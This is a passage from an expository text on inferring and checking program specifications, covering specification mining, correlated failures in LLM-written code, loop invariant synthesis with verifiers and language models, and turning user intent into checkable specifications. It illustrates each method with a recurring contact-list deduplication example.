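Daikon's rules are about values, but many rules are about the order in which a program does things. For example, a program that accepts network connections has to create a socket (its end of a connection), prepare it, accept connections through it, and then close it. Ammons, Bodík and Larus built a miner that learns such rules from running programs (*Mining Specifications*, 2002).

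The miner records each call to a shared library of functions, along with its inputs and outputs. It links two calls if one uses a value that the other produced, and cuts the record into small groups of linked calls. It then replaces specific values with standard names, so that operations on socket 7 and socket 10 look the same. From these groups, a learning algorithm builds an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow represents a call, and any path from start to finish is a permitted order of calls. Finally, the miner removes the arrows that runs rarely follow, and a person inspects the result.

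Removing rare arrows requires the assumption that rare behaviour is wrong. Ammons and colleagues explain that the miner needs some such assumption because, if the records may contain errors and nothing marks which ones do, they are compatible with any set of correct behaviours and "there is no basis on which to choose". The researchers therefore assume that a working program mostly uses the library correctly, which *Specification Mining*, a summary of the project, states as the maxim "Common behavior is correct behavior."

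The researchers tried the miner on programs for X11, a system for displaying windows. Under the copy-and-paste rule in X11's manual, a program that claims ownership of the selected text must supply the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that led to the claim. When the researchers gave the miner all the programs' records at once, it failed to find this rule, because there were few records and several programs broke the rule.

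The researchers mined a rule from one program's record, then tested 15 other programs against it one by one, updating the rule as they went. Four passed. An expert examined the other 11 and found that the rule was too narrow in six cases, three programs used the mechanism harmlessly for other purposes, and two had bugs. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the rule in the manual.

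This is a good result for a small experiment, but the expert had the manual as the standard for deciding whether to widen the rule or reject the program. The owner of the contact list has no manual and would have to settle eleven such disagreements from memory.

### Treating rare code as a mistake

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues mined rules from source code without running it. They looked for "beliefs", which are things the programmer must have, or may have, assumed when writing the code.

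A tool can find some mistakes without knowing what the programmer wanted, by looking for assumptions in the code that contradict each other. In one piece of the Linux operating system, the code checks whether a pointer (a variable that holds a location in memory) is null, meaning that it points nowhere. If it is null, the code tries to print an error message using the data at that location, which can crash the system. Using that data assumes that the pointer isn't null, which contradicts the result of the check, so there must be a mistake.

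Other beliefs are only probable. If a call to `lock` is followed by a call to `unlock` in 999 places out of 1,000, the exception is probably a bug. If the two occur together only once, it may be a coincidence. To rank such cases, the researchers used the score

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of places checked, *e* is the number that follow the pattern, and *p*₀ is usually 0.9. A pattern that holds in 999 places out of 1,000 scores 10.4, one that holds in 99 out of 100 scores 3.0, and one that holds in 9 out of 10 scores 0. The researchers inspected the exceptions to the highest-scoring patterns first and stopped when too many turned out to be false alarms.

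They applied several versions of these methods to Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system.

| Problem | Method | Errors | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory or pointless checks for null pointers | contradiction | 205 | 40 |
| Unsafe use of pointers supplied by users' programs | contradiction | 35 | 19 |
| Failure to check whether a function returned a null pointer | counting | 195 | 37 |
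| Use of memory after the program has released it | counting | 23 | 11 |
| A missing second step, such as `unlock` after `lock` | counting | 23 | 11 |

The researchers would have found many more false alarms if they had inspected every report. Still, they found hundreds of real errors without anyone writing down the rules, and many of their reports led to fixes.

Counting worked because, as Engler and colleagues put it, "Programmers are usually right." Linux had hundreds or thousands of contributors with little coordination, so most of their mistakes were scattered. But programmers had pasted one null-pointer mistake into twenty places, and one missing `unlock` into five device drivers. The search for contradictions can catch all twenty null-pointer mistakes, because each copy contradicts itself. Counting is more vulnerable to copied mistakes, because every copy makes the correct pattern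 look less common.

### When the error is the rule

The central problem with mining is that it records what the code does, so a consistent error becomes a rule. Program C deletes both of Ben's records on every run. A miner would infer that an address occurring more than once in the original list never appears in the result. Every run would fit that rule, and the code has no internal inconsistency that would reveal the error. If an agent later repaired Program C, the repair would violate the mined rule.

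A rule can also outlast the reason for it. Engler and colleagues describe a commercial system in which one function could originally fail, so the code that called it checked for failure. The function later changed and could no longer fail, but programmers kept copying the old check into new code. The researchers noticed this because only some of the code that called the function included the check. If all of it had, counting examples would have made the check look necessary.

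One remedy is to mine many independent programs, which works best for rules that apply to everyone, such as closing a socket after use. Ernst and colleagues also tried Daikon on 424 student solutions to the same programming exercise. They picked eight relevant rules from the solutions with perfect grades and counted how many of them each student's program followed. Most programs with the perfect grade of 18 followed at least four, while those with a grade of 12 followed two or three. Good programs apparently share more sensible rules than bad ones, although the researchers used the grades to decide which rules to count.

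Other people's programs are weaker evidence of how the contact list should work, because owners want different things. A firm that bills Ana separately for two accounts may be right to keep both of her records. Even if a thousand other owners had independently chosen to keep only the newest record, this owner might still want the records merged.

A second remedy is to mine a program before and after a change and compare the rules. Engler and colleagues suggest checking new versions of stable code against the rules implied by the old ones. In the `replace` experiment, the researchers mined the program again after the programmers had added their feature. Most of the rules were the same, and the differences they examined matched the intended change. This method suits coding agents well because they change programs so often. If an agent replaces Program A with Program B, the owner might see that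 the rule "the first record on the list is always returned" has gone and "each returned record is the newest for its address" has appeared, and both changes are easy to judge.

But a comparison can't reveal an error that both versions contain. If the leftover check that discards undated records were still in the code, "every returned record has a date" would be on the list before and after the next change, so a report of the differences would omit it.

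The remaining remedy is to have a person approve each rule, which is the only way to give a rule authority but takes a lot of work. For `replace`, Daikon found more than 9,000 rules that were the same whether it used 2,500 or 3,000 tests. Later versions left out many uninteresting rules, but an owner faced with even a hundred would probably start approving them without reading. It would be better to show only the rules that a change affects or that different candidate programs disagree about, each with an example from the list, because "Ana will get two newsletters" is much easier to judge than a formula about addresses.

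It may also help to look beyond the code. Shape of Code's *Specification based programming* (2026) notes that rewriting a program built from layers of vibe-coded changes assumes somebody can extract an accurate specification from it. The post suggests updating a specification from the transcript of each working session as the program develops. A transcript would contain the owner's request to merge Ben's records, which the code might not reflect.

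### Miners that use language models

Daikon can find only rules that fit its templates, while a language model can propose almost any rule and can draw on names and comments as well as the program's behaviour. Engler and colleagues used names simply, by searching for functions whose names contained words such as "lock" or "free". A language model can guess much more about a function's purpose from a name such as `remove_duplicate_customers`, and may even propose a rule that the code breaks.

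The result depends on how the miner handles a mismatch between the code and the mined specification. *SpecPylot* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write preconditions and postconditions for a Python program. A second tool, CrossHair, then searches for an input on which the program violates them. If it finds one, the model revises the conditions and leaves the program unchanged.

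SpecPylot's final conditions passed CrossHair's search for 16 of 20 small programs using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for 15 using GPT-4o. For the rest, CrossHair found no violation but couldn't finish searching. Ayon and Ahmed stress that even a pass doesn't prove the program correct, and describe the conditions as best-effort suggestions. The experiment cost about a dollar per model.

Suppose SpecPylot's model generates a rule for Program A that no two returned records share an address, even if the capitalization differs. CrossHair might find a counterexample like Ana's two records, and the model would then weaken the rule to cover only exact matches. The new rule would describe Program A accurately, but the tool would have discarded the rule the owner wanted. Rejected rules are therefore worth showing to the owner, because each one marks a place where the code differs from what a reader would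 expect.

Other miners also revise the rules and leave the program unchanged, but they do so in different ways. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop in which a model generates candidate rules, a tool checks them, and the system either deletes the rejected ones or has a model rewrite them. In tests with six models on C programs, deletion was more efficient, while rewriting was better at correcting mistakes.

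Models also write many rules that are wrong or useless. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked several models to add assertions (conditions that a program checks as it runs) to correct programs. They scored the assertions on whether they held when the correct program ran, and on whether they failed when the program contained a planted mistake. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 on the first measure and only 0.26 on the second. For example, an assertion that a list's length is at least 0 holds on the correct program but can't catch a mistake, because it is always true.

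Training improved both scores considerably, but the training method relied on trusted programs, each of which had passed more than 30 tests. The researchers kept assertions that held on these programs and failed on faulty versions of them. Nobody has a trusted version of the contact-list program. The names and comments in AI-written code are also weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that misread the prompt may have written them to match its misreading.

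### When a few models write much of the code

Agents now write a lot of code. If they mostly use a few models, and those models tend to make the same mistakes, a thousand programs may provide far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence about what is correct.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) by repeating an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. In the original, 27 programmers independently wrote programs for a simulated missile-defence system from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed a set of 200 tests and ran each on a million random inputs.

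If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₄₈).

A similar calculation gives *P*₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The expected number of inputs on which at least two fail together is then 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁), or about 115. The actual number was 429. Programs shared failures even when different agents had written them in different languages. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

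The programs still differed enough for majority voting to help. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible groups of three didn't fail at all.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found less benefit from voting. They used 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 would share one failure on average (10 × 10 / 100). The programs in the study shared far more failures than independence would produce. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the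 programs in a group came from one model, voting produced less than 30% of that gain. Using different models helped much more than using different languages or prompts. Nogueira and colleagues also read the code and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. It examined 86,726 errors made by seven models in four languages and found that the patterns differed substantially between models. But it covered only errors that stopped a program from compiling or made it crash, not wrong outputs. Wrong outputs are the errors a miner is most likely to learn as rules, because the program runs normally.

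Both studies of shared failures used detailed specifications. A prompt like the one the contact list's owner wrote leaves far more room for interpretation, so models probably share even more misreadings of such prompts, though neither study tested this.

Copied decisions can mislead a miner by inflating Engler's score, *z*. For a given proportion of examples that follow a pattern, *z* grows with the square root of the number of examples, *n*. If one model makes the same decision in a hundred programs, and a miner counts each as a separate example, the score is ten times as high as it should be. A pattern that holds in ten independent cases out of ten scores about 1, but the same ten decisions copied a hundred times each score about 10.5. A miner could partly correct for this by giving less weight to code from the same model, but it would need data on which model wrote each program.

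The assumption that common behaviour is correct is still a good guide to slips, such as forgetting to release a lock in one place out of a thousand, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Contradictions also remain good evidence of an error, because they don't depend on a majority. But the assumption is much weaker for decisions that every program made the same way because every model interpreted the request the same way. Suppose a hundred owners have contact-list programs that treat ana@x.org and ANA@x.org as different people, and one of them notices and has theirs corrected. A miner that compared all the programs would rank the corrected one as the likely mistake.

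## Inferring invariants that a computer can prove

A mined rule fits the recorded runs but may fail on the next one, while a proof covers every run. Programs called verifiers can construct such proofs largely automatically, but when the code contains a loop, they first need the right invariant.

### Three conditions for a loop

A verifier handles code without loops by turning each line into a formula relating the values before and after it runs. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether any input would break the postcondition. If the solver proves that none would, the code is correct. Loops are harder to verify because the contact list might have five records or 40,000, and the verifier can't write a separate formula for every possible number of passes. It needs an argument about a single pass that holds however many passes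 came before.

Let *P* be what is true before the loop, *B* the test that decides whether the loop continues, *S* the code inside it and *Q* the postcondition. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, call an invariant *I* inductive if it meets three conditions:

1. *P* implies *I*, so *I* is true at the start.
2. If *I* and *B* are true and *S* runs once, *I* is still true afterwards.
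3. If *I* is true and *B* is false, then *Q* is true.

Here is the loop of Program A, which keeps the first record for each exact address.

```
result, seen, i = [], set(), 0
while i < len(records):
    r = records[i]
    if r.address not in seen:
        result.append(r)
        seen.add(r.address)
    i = i + 1
```

The new list is `result`, the addresses already seen are in `seen`, and `i` counts the records processed so far. The postcondition is that no two records in `result` have exactly the same address.

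The postcondition itself doesn't work as the invariant. It is true at the start, when `result` is empty, and it trivially implies itself at the end, but it fails the second condition. It allows a state where `result` contains Ben's record R3 and `seen` is empty, because `result` has no duplicates yet. A real run can't reach this state, because the program always updates `result` and `seen` together. But a proof that uses only this invariant has to consider it. If the next record is R4, which is also Ben's, its address isn't in `seen`, so the program adds it and `result` then has two records for Ben.

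We can fix this by adding a second claim to the invariant, that `seen` contains exactly the addresses of the records in `result`. Both are empty at the start, so the claim holds. If a pass finds the record's address in `seen`, neither changes. Otherwise, no record in `result` has that address, so adding the record creates no duplicate. The program also adds the address to `seen`, so the two still match. The invariant therefore holds when the loop ends, and because it includes the postcondition, the proof covers every possible list.

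To prove that the loop also ends, a verifier needs a number that shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero, such as the number of records left.

An invariant can also be true and survive every pass but be too weak to prove the goal. In Li and colleagues' example, a program starts with *a* = 0 and adds or subtracts 1 in each of *m* passes, and the goal is to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. GPT-4o proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, where *j* is the number of the current pass. This is true, but the end of the loop establishes only that *j* is greater than *m*, which puts no upper limit on *j* and so doesn't keep *a* within the required range. The proof succeeds once the invariant also states that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1.

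### Guessing many conditions and deleting the wrong ones

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *LimICE*), so many methods guess conditions and check them. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes one of the simplest. Houdini generates many candidate conditions from fixed patterns and has a checker test them all, assuming that every candidate is true. It deletes those that the checker refutes and runs the checker again, because some of the remaining candidates may have depended on the deleted ones. It stops when the checker refutes none of the remaining candidates.

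Flanagan and Leino used this to infer preconditions, postconditions and conditions on stored data in Java programs, but it also works for loops. Here is what happens to six guesses about Program A, all true at the start.

| Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `i` is 0 | refuted | – | – |
| `result` has at most one record | kept | refuted | – |
| No two records in `result` share an address, ignoring capitals | kept | refuted | – |
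| `result` has at most `i` records | kept | kept | kept |
| No two records in `result` share an exact address | kept | kept | kept |
| `seen` contains exactly the addresses in `result` | kept | kept | kept |

In round 1, the checker assumes that `i` is 0, so it considers only the first pass. After that pass `i` is 1, so the checker drops the guess. It can then consider a second pass that adds Ana's record R2 to a list containing R1, which refutes the next two guesses. It keeps the other three because it can prove that each still holds after a pass if all three held before it.

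The process has to stop because the set of guesses is finite and shrinks each time. It also always finds the largest set of guesses that the checker can't refute. Extra assumptions only make a condition easier to prove, so wrong guesses can't cause Houdini to delete conditions that support one another. But Houdini can delete a true condition if nobody guessed another condition needed to prove it. Without the guess about `seen`, it would have deleted the true condition about exact addresses as well.

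Houdini guessed 25,703 conditions for a 36,000-line program, and the checker refuted all but 31% of them. Many of those left were trivial or redundant, but adding them to the program cut the checker's warnings about possible errors from 3,615 to 774. People spent nine hours inspecting a hundred of the warnings and found three real errors. Flanagan and Leino were surprised that the refuted guesses, each shown with the reason it was refuted, were what helped users most. For Program A, these include the guess about capitals, which Daikon might have kept.

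### Learning from counterexamples

Houdini can delete guesses but can't combine them with "or". *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2013) introduced a more flexible method. A learner proposes a whole invariant, and a verifier, called the teacher, returns a counterexample if the invariant fails. The learner has no access to the program and looks for a simple formula that fits all the examples it has received so far.

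The teacher's response depends on which of the three conditions fails. If the invariant is false at the start, the teacher returns a state (the values of all the variables at one moment) that the invariant should have included. If the invariant is too weak to prove the postcondition, the teacher returns a state that it should have excluded. If a pass breaks the invariant, the teacher has two states, one before the pass that satisfies the invariant and one after it that doesn't. The pair doesn't show whether the invariant should exclude the first or include the second. Earlier methods picked one arbitrarily, which could rule out the invariant they were looking for. Garg and colleagues instead give the learner both states and require any invariant that includes the first to include the second. This requirement is an implication, the third kind of information in the name, after examples and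 counterexamples.

In the bad pass, `result` contains R3, `seen` is empty and R4 comes next. If R4 is the last record, the loop then ends with two Bens in `result`. A learner that proposes an invariant including the states before and after this pass will be given the second as a state to exclude, and the pair then forces it to exclude the first too. One simple way is to require `seen` to contain every address in `result`, which is the condition the proof was missing.

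In Garg and colleagues' example, a program searches an array of 100 numbers and sets *j* to 1 when it finds a 1. The caller guarantees a 1 at position *p*. The right invariant is "if *i* > *p*, then *j* = 1", which Houdini couldn't build from separate guesses because it is equivalent to "*i* ≤ *p* or *j* = 1". After a few examples, a learner might propose "if *i* > 50, then *j* = 1". This can be wrong and still fit every good and bad example so far, in which case a teacher limited to good and bad examples can't show the learner the mistake. A teacher that can also give pairs can show it a pass from *i* = 50 to *i* = 51 during which *j* stays 0.

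If the learner chooses from a finite set of formulas that includes a correct one, and every guess fits all the examples so far, it will eventually find a correct formula, because each wrong guess produces a new example that rules it out.

### Language models that propose invariants

Language models can propose invariants that don't fit a fixed pattern, and their mistakes matter less here than usual because the verifier rejects an invariant that doesn't work. Lemur and Loopy, both published in 2024, were early systems that combined a language model with a verifier.

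The hard part now is giving the model useful feedback. When Li and colleagues told their model only that its proposed conditions were correct but insufficient, it proposed the goal itself as the invariant, which fails the second condition. Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write out its reasoning for why the proof works. A model translates the steps into formulas, and a solver looks for a step that doesn't follow. In the example with *m* passes, the model had inferred "*j* is *m* + 1" from "*j* is greater than *m*". After LORIS flagged this step, the model added the missing limit on *j*. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs.

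LimICE, a tool by Fan and colleagues, combines a language model with ICE. The model proposes short conditions, and an ordinary search program combines them into candidates for the verifier. Each condition that passes becomes an assumption for the next, much as the condition about `seen` lets the verifier prove that there are no duplicates. If the search runs out of candidates, a conventional ICE learner tries to find the missing condition. With DeepSeek V3.2, LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems in linear arithmetic, while the best method without a language model solved 263. On 50 nonlinear problems, which may involve products of variables, the figures were 47 and 20. With a model of only 7 billion parameters, LimICE still solved 326 of the linear problems, partly because the conventional learner made up for the model's failures.

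These results show that computers can now find most of the invariants that small programs like these need, but in each case the benchmark supplied the property to prove. Writing that property is a separate task, which *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on 164 short programming problems. Models received a description of each problem and a correct program, and had to write a specification for Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs. A specification passed if a prover could show that it accepted all the known correct outputs and couldn't show that it accepted any of ten incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate, at 28.05%, followed by GPT-5 at 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 14.63%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 1.22%.

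These scores understate how good the specifications were. The prover was a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and for human experts' specifications, it could confirm on only 30.49% of the problems that they accepted all the correct outputs. A proof attempt can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which. Many of the models' specifications also failed because of invalid Rocq syntax rather than a misunderstanding of the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better.

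### Proving the wrong thing

The proof that Program A never returns two records with exactly the same address holds for every list. But an owner who wanted Program B still has two records for Ana, and a verifier could prove the same postcondition for Program C or for a program that always returns an empty list.

A more exact postcondition would exclude the empty list. For example, a model could read Program A and infer that `result` contains only the first record for each exact address. A verifier could prove this too, with a slightly longer invariant, and Programs B and C would both violate it. But the proof is no evidence that A does what the owner wanted, because the model derived the condition from the code. An accurate model would have produced a condition that the code satisfies, whatever the code did.

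The same problem affects tools that write specifications for existing programs. In *AutoReSpec*, Ayon and Ahmed (2026) had language models write specifications for 72 Java programs from the code, using a verifier's error messages to correct mistakes. The models produced specifications that passed the verifier for 67 of the programs. Such specifications are useful for documenting code, but they can also document its bugs.

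*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a bug in a C compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude Code. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. The letter "n" isn't among them, so the function rejects `nullptr`, a keyword in recent versions of C. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function's own code, it included the rule that only words starting with those 16 characters can be keywords, so the function satisfied the specification despite the bug.

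Ding and colleagues' tool, FM-Agent, instead infers what a function should do from the code that calls it. The resulting specification covered all the standard keywords from C89 to C23, so the function violated it, and a four-line test program confirmed the bug. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four large systems written by coding agents, 339 of them in the compiler. A simpler version that inferred specifications only from each function's own code found 57 in the compiler. That version also lacked FM-Agent's step-by-step reasoning, so the use of calling code doesn't explain the whole difference. FM-Agent doesn't prove anything, because its reasoning is done by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it reports a bug only after triggering it with a test.

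Callers are a second source of evidence about what a function is for. If another program sends one newsletter for each record that Program A returns, a model could infer that each customer should appear only once, and Program A would fail that check. But if the same agent wrote both programs from the same misreading of the prompt, the caller would probably repeat the mistake. If the owner runs Program A directly, it has no caller. For functions without callers, FM-Agent relies on the code and on background documents such as the C standard, but the contact list has no such documents.

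### Assumptions that a reader can reject

Trying to prove something about a program can reveal unwritten assumptions that the proof depends on. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. One function reads four bytes of memory without checking that they are there. The paper's tool, BMC-Agent, first proposed the precondition that the memory address not be null. The checker then found a case in which the address was valid but fewer than four bytes could be read from it. No caller in the example could cause this, so BMC-Agent changed the precondition to require four readable bytes. A programmer who reads that precondition learns what any new caller must guarantee, and may decide that the function should do the check itself.

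But adding preconditions is also an easy way to get rid of counterexamples. Suppose a model is trying to prove that Program A returns no two addresses that differ only in capitals, and the checker returns Ana's two records as a counterexample. The model could add the precondition that every address on the original list is in lower case, and the proof would succeed. Sun and colleagues warn that it means nothing by itself when a counterexample disappears, so before accepting a new precondition, BMC-Agent uses a solver to look for callers that could violate it. The solver can't do this for a list that the owner types in, but the owner can read the precondition and see that it's false.

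Axioms, which are statements the verifier accepts without proof, need the same scrutiny. Chen and colleagues warn that misusing one can invalidate the entire verification. If a model declared as an axiom that converting an address to lower case never changes it, the verifier could again prove that Program A has no duplicates of any kind. Anyone who relies on a proof should therefore see its preconditions and axioms along with its conclusion.

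### Rules that nearly everyone wants

We can infer some properties without knowing what a particular owner wants. Hardly anybody wants a program to read memory that doesn't belong to it, divide by zero or crash on a blank address. Any sensible reading of the owner's request also implies that the program must not invent customers or delete Cy. The rule against deleting Cy excludes the program that returns an empty list, but Program C satisfies both rules.

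BMC-Agent is most useful for general properties like these. Its agents, which run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, decide what to check and how to divide a large program. A conventional checker then tries every input up to a set number of loop passes. A clean result holds only within that limit. If the limit were ten passes, a clean result for Program A would cover lists of up to ten records, but not the owner's 40,000. On 29 Linux driver tasks with known errors, the checker found 10 alone and 18 with the agents' help.

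Sun and colleagues also proposed 42 fixes to the Linux maintainers, who had merged 14 by November 23, 2026. Most of these concerned drivers that cleaned up incorrectly after a failure, for example by turning off a clock that the device still needed. The maintainers had not written specifications for BMC-Agent to check, but they recognized these faults when they saw them. Sun and colleagues confirmed another 68 defects in eleven other projects.

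Faults that depend on what a particular function is supposed to do are harder to find this way. Sun and colleagues ran both tools on VibeOS, reviewed the results by hand, and confirmed 21 bugs from BMC-Agent and 20 from FM-Agent. Six of FM-Agent's bugs, but none of BMC-Agent's, involved functions that did not do what their documentation said, such as a sound driver that reported success after playing only part of a recording. Nearly all of BMC-Agent's bugs were arithmetic or memory errors, and Program A can keep both of Ana's records without making either kind of error.

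## Writing specifications from the user's words and checking them

A specification that a model writes from a program's code can't show that the owner wanted a different program. The owner's request is better evidence of what they wanted, so several research groups now have models turn it into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri calls this "intent formalization".

### From a few tests to a complete language

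Lahiri's proposal covers four kinds of specification, each determining more of a program's behaviour than the one before. If the owner wants Program B, the four specifications might look like this.

| Kind of specification | For the contact list | What a computer does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | The five records should give R2, R4 and R5 | Runs the program on those records |
| Code contracts | No two returned records share an address, ignoring capitals | Checks every run as it happens |
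| Logical contracts | For every possible list, the result has exactly one record per address, and it is the newest | Tries to prove it for all lists |
| Domain-specific languages | "One per address, ignore capitals, keep newest", in a small language for cleaning up lists | Generates the program |

A domain-specific language is a small language for one kind of task. A specification in such a language is complete enough for a compiler to produce the code from it.

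Lahiri doesn't think every program needs the last row. A team can begin with a few tests at the points where different models would probably write different code, as TiCoder does, and specify more only where reliability matters. This works well for the contact list. Each of the six programs returns a different list from the five records, so the single test in the table is enough to distinguish Program B from the other five. But a program that returned R2, R4 and R5 whatever list it received would also pass.

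Much of the evidence for the proposal comes from Lahiri's own group at Microsoft, and he acknowledges that it mostly concerns benchmark problems.

### Specifications in plain English

Developers have taken up a less formal method called spec-driven development. A developer and an agent first write a document describing what the software should do, and then the agent writes the code from it. The best-known tools are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. Spec Kit leads the developer through a "constitution" of project principles, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025.

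For the contact list, such a document might include the sentence "each customer appears once, with their most recent details". The owner can read that and object to it more easily than to a page of formulas. But a computer can't check it, because it doesn't define when two records belong to the same customer. The agent has to interpret it when writing the code, and could still leave Ana on the list twice. Lahiri sees the two methods as complementary, since a model could turn the agreed document into specifications that a computer can check.

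An owner who returns to the software after a year may find no specification, or several that disagree. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), Kiro's specifications disappear once the feature ships, while Spec Kit produces about eight files per specification and a new branch of the project for each change.

There is little evidence on whether the documents help. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* says that no earlier study had looked at the modern practice broadly, and that nobody knows whether it avoids the problems of older specification-first methods. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, report 128 runs on 32 features in five projects. Having agents check each document against the existing code raised quality by 0.15 on a five-point scale, as scored by a language model. This small gain measures the value of the added checks rather than the documents.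 A more useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a written specification.

### What generated specifications have caught

Specifications that a computer can check are easier to evaluate, because researchers can count the bugs they catch. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues did this in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), using 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects with each program before and after its repair. They gave GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, the comments describing each affected function and asked for postconditions. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the repaired program satisfied it on every test and the faulty one violated it on at least one.

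Together the two models caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. GPT-4 caught 47 with its best prompt. One faulty function was supposed to wrap text to a given width, and its comment described the width as the number of characters per line. GPT-4 wrote the postcondition that no line is longer than the width. The function violated this postcondition by indenting later lines too far.

Daikon, which learns rules from program runs, did much worse. The researchers tried it on 101 bugs that either these postconditions or a test-writing tool had caught. Daikon distinguished the faulty program from the repaired one in three cases, and two of the three rules that did so held only for the tests.

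But a developer in 2023 couldn't simply have adopted what GPT-4 wrote. On these projects, a single postcondition from its best prompt was valid code and passed all the tests on the repaired program only 39% of the time. The researchers asked for ten postconditions per function and could pick out the good ones because they had the repaired program, which a developer still looking for the bug doesn't have.

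Results have improved since. *SpecMind* (2026) reports that the same method caught 16% of a random sample of 384 Defects4J bugs, and 28% with more attempts. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) has models write preconditions as well, because without them a verifier will report errors on inputs the function was never meant to handle.

The most ambitious results involve domain-specific languages. Internet standards describe the format of each kind of network message in prose and diagrams, and attackers exploit mistakes in the programs that read those messages. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 agents to translate 20 of these descriptions into 3D, a small language for message formats. An existing compiler turns a 3D specification into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages the specification allows.

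To test the specifications, the researchers labelled sample messages as valid or invalid with Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. For nine of the 20 formats, at least one specification agreed with every label. For the other 11, Wireshark disagreed with the written standard, usually because Wireshark was too permissive. Two of the researchers corrected those labels by hand, and 3DGen then had a passing specification for all 20 formats.

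This is impressive for GPT-4, but it depended on published standards and on people who read them closely. Specifications that passed the tests could also differ on which messages were valid, and some did for seven of the eight formats where 3DGen had several passing specifications. One specification for a format called ARP wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a message, and passed because no test message had any. 3DGen can search for a message that one specification accepts and another rejects, and show it to a person, who then has to decide whether it is valid.

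### Measuring soundness and completeness

A specification is unsound if it rejects behaviour the user would accept, and incomplete if it accepts behaviour the user would reject. Nobody can check for either flaw directly, because the user's intent isn't written down. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) estimates both from tests.

Let *T* be a set of tests, each an input *i* with a correct output *o*, and let φ(*i*, *o*) mean that the specification accepts *o* for *i*. The specification is sound with respect to *T* if φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every test. To measure completeness, we alter the correct outputs to get a set *M* of pairs (*i*, *o*′) with wrong outputs, and calculate the share that the specification rejects:

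completeness = (number of pairs in *M* for which φ(*i*, *o*′) is false) / (number of pairs in *M*).

Neither calculation needs a program, so a tool can check a specification before anyone writes the code.

Suppose the owner wants Program B. There is one test, with the five records as input, R2, R4 and R5 as the correct output, and four wrong outputs. The table compares three specifications, all of which also require every returned record to come from the original list.

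| Output | No exact address repeats | No address repeats, ignoring case | The same, and every original address survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2, R4, R5 (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The empty list | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| R1, R2, R3, R5 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| R2, R4, R5, R5 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| R2, R3, R4, R5 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

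All three specifications are sound on this test, and the last has a perfect score for completeness. Yet it accepts the list R1, R3 and R5, which keeps each person's oldest record. The score doesn't reflect this because that list wasn't among the four wrong outputs. Adding a rule to keep the newest record would improve the specification but couldn't raise its score.

The choice of wrong outputs therefore matters a great deal. Lahiri's 2024 tool makes simple random changes, such as dropping an element from a list, whereas a real program is more likely to keep the wrong record for every customer. Endres and colleagues saw this effect when they scored postconditions on faulty programs instead of altered outputs. The simple conditions they requested from GPT-4 rejected 52% of the faulty programs on average, but only 40% of those in which a model had made mistakes without being asked to.

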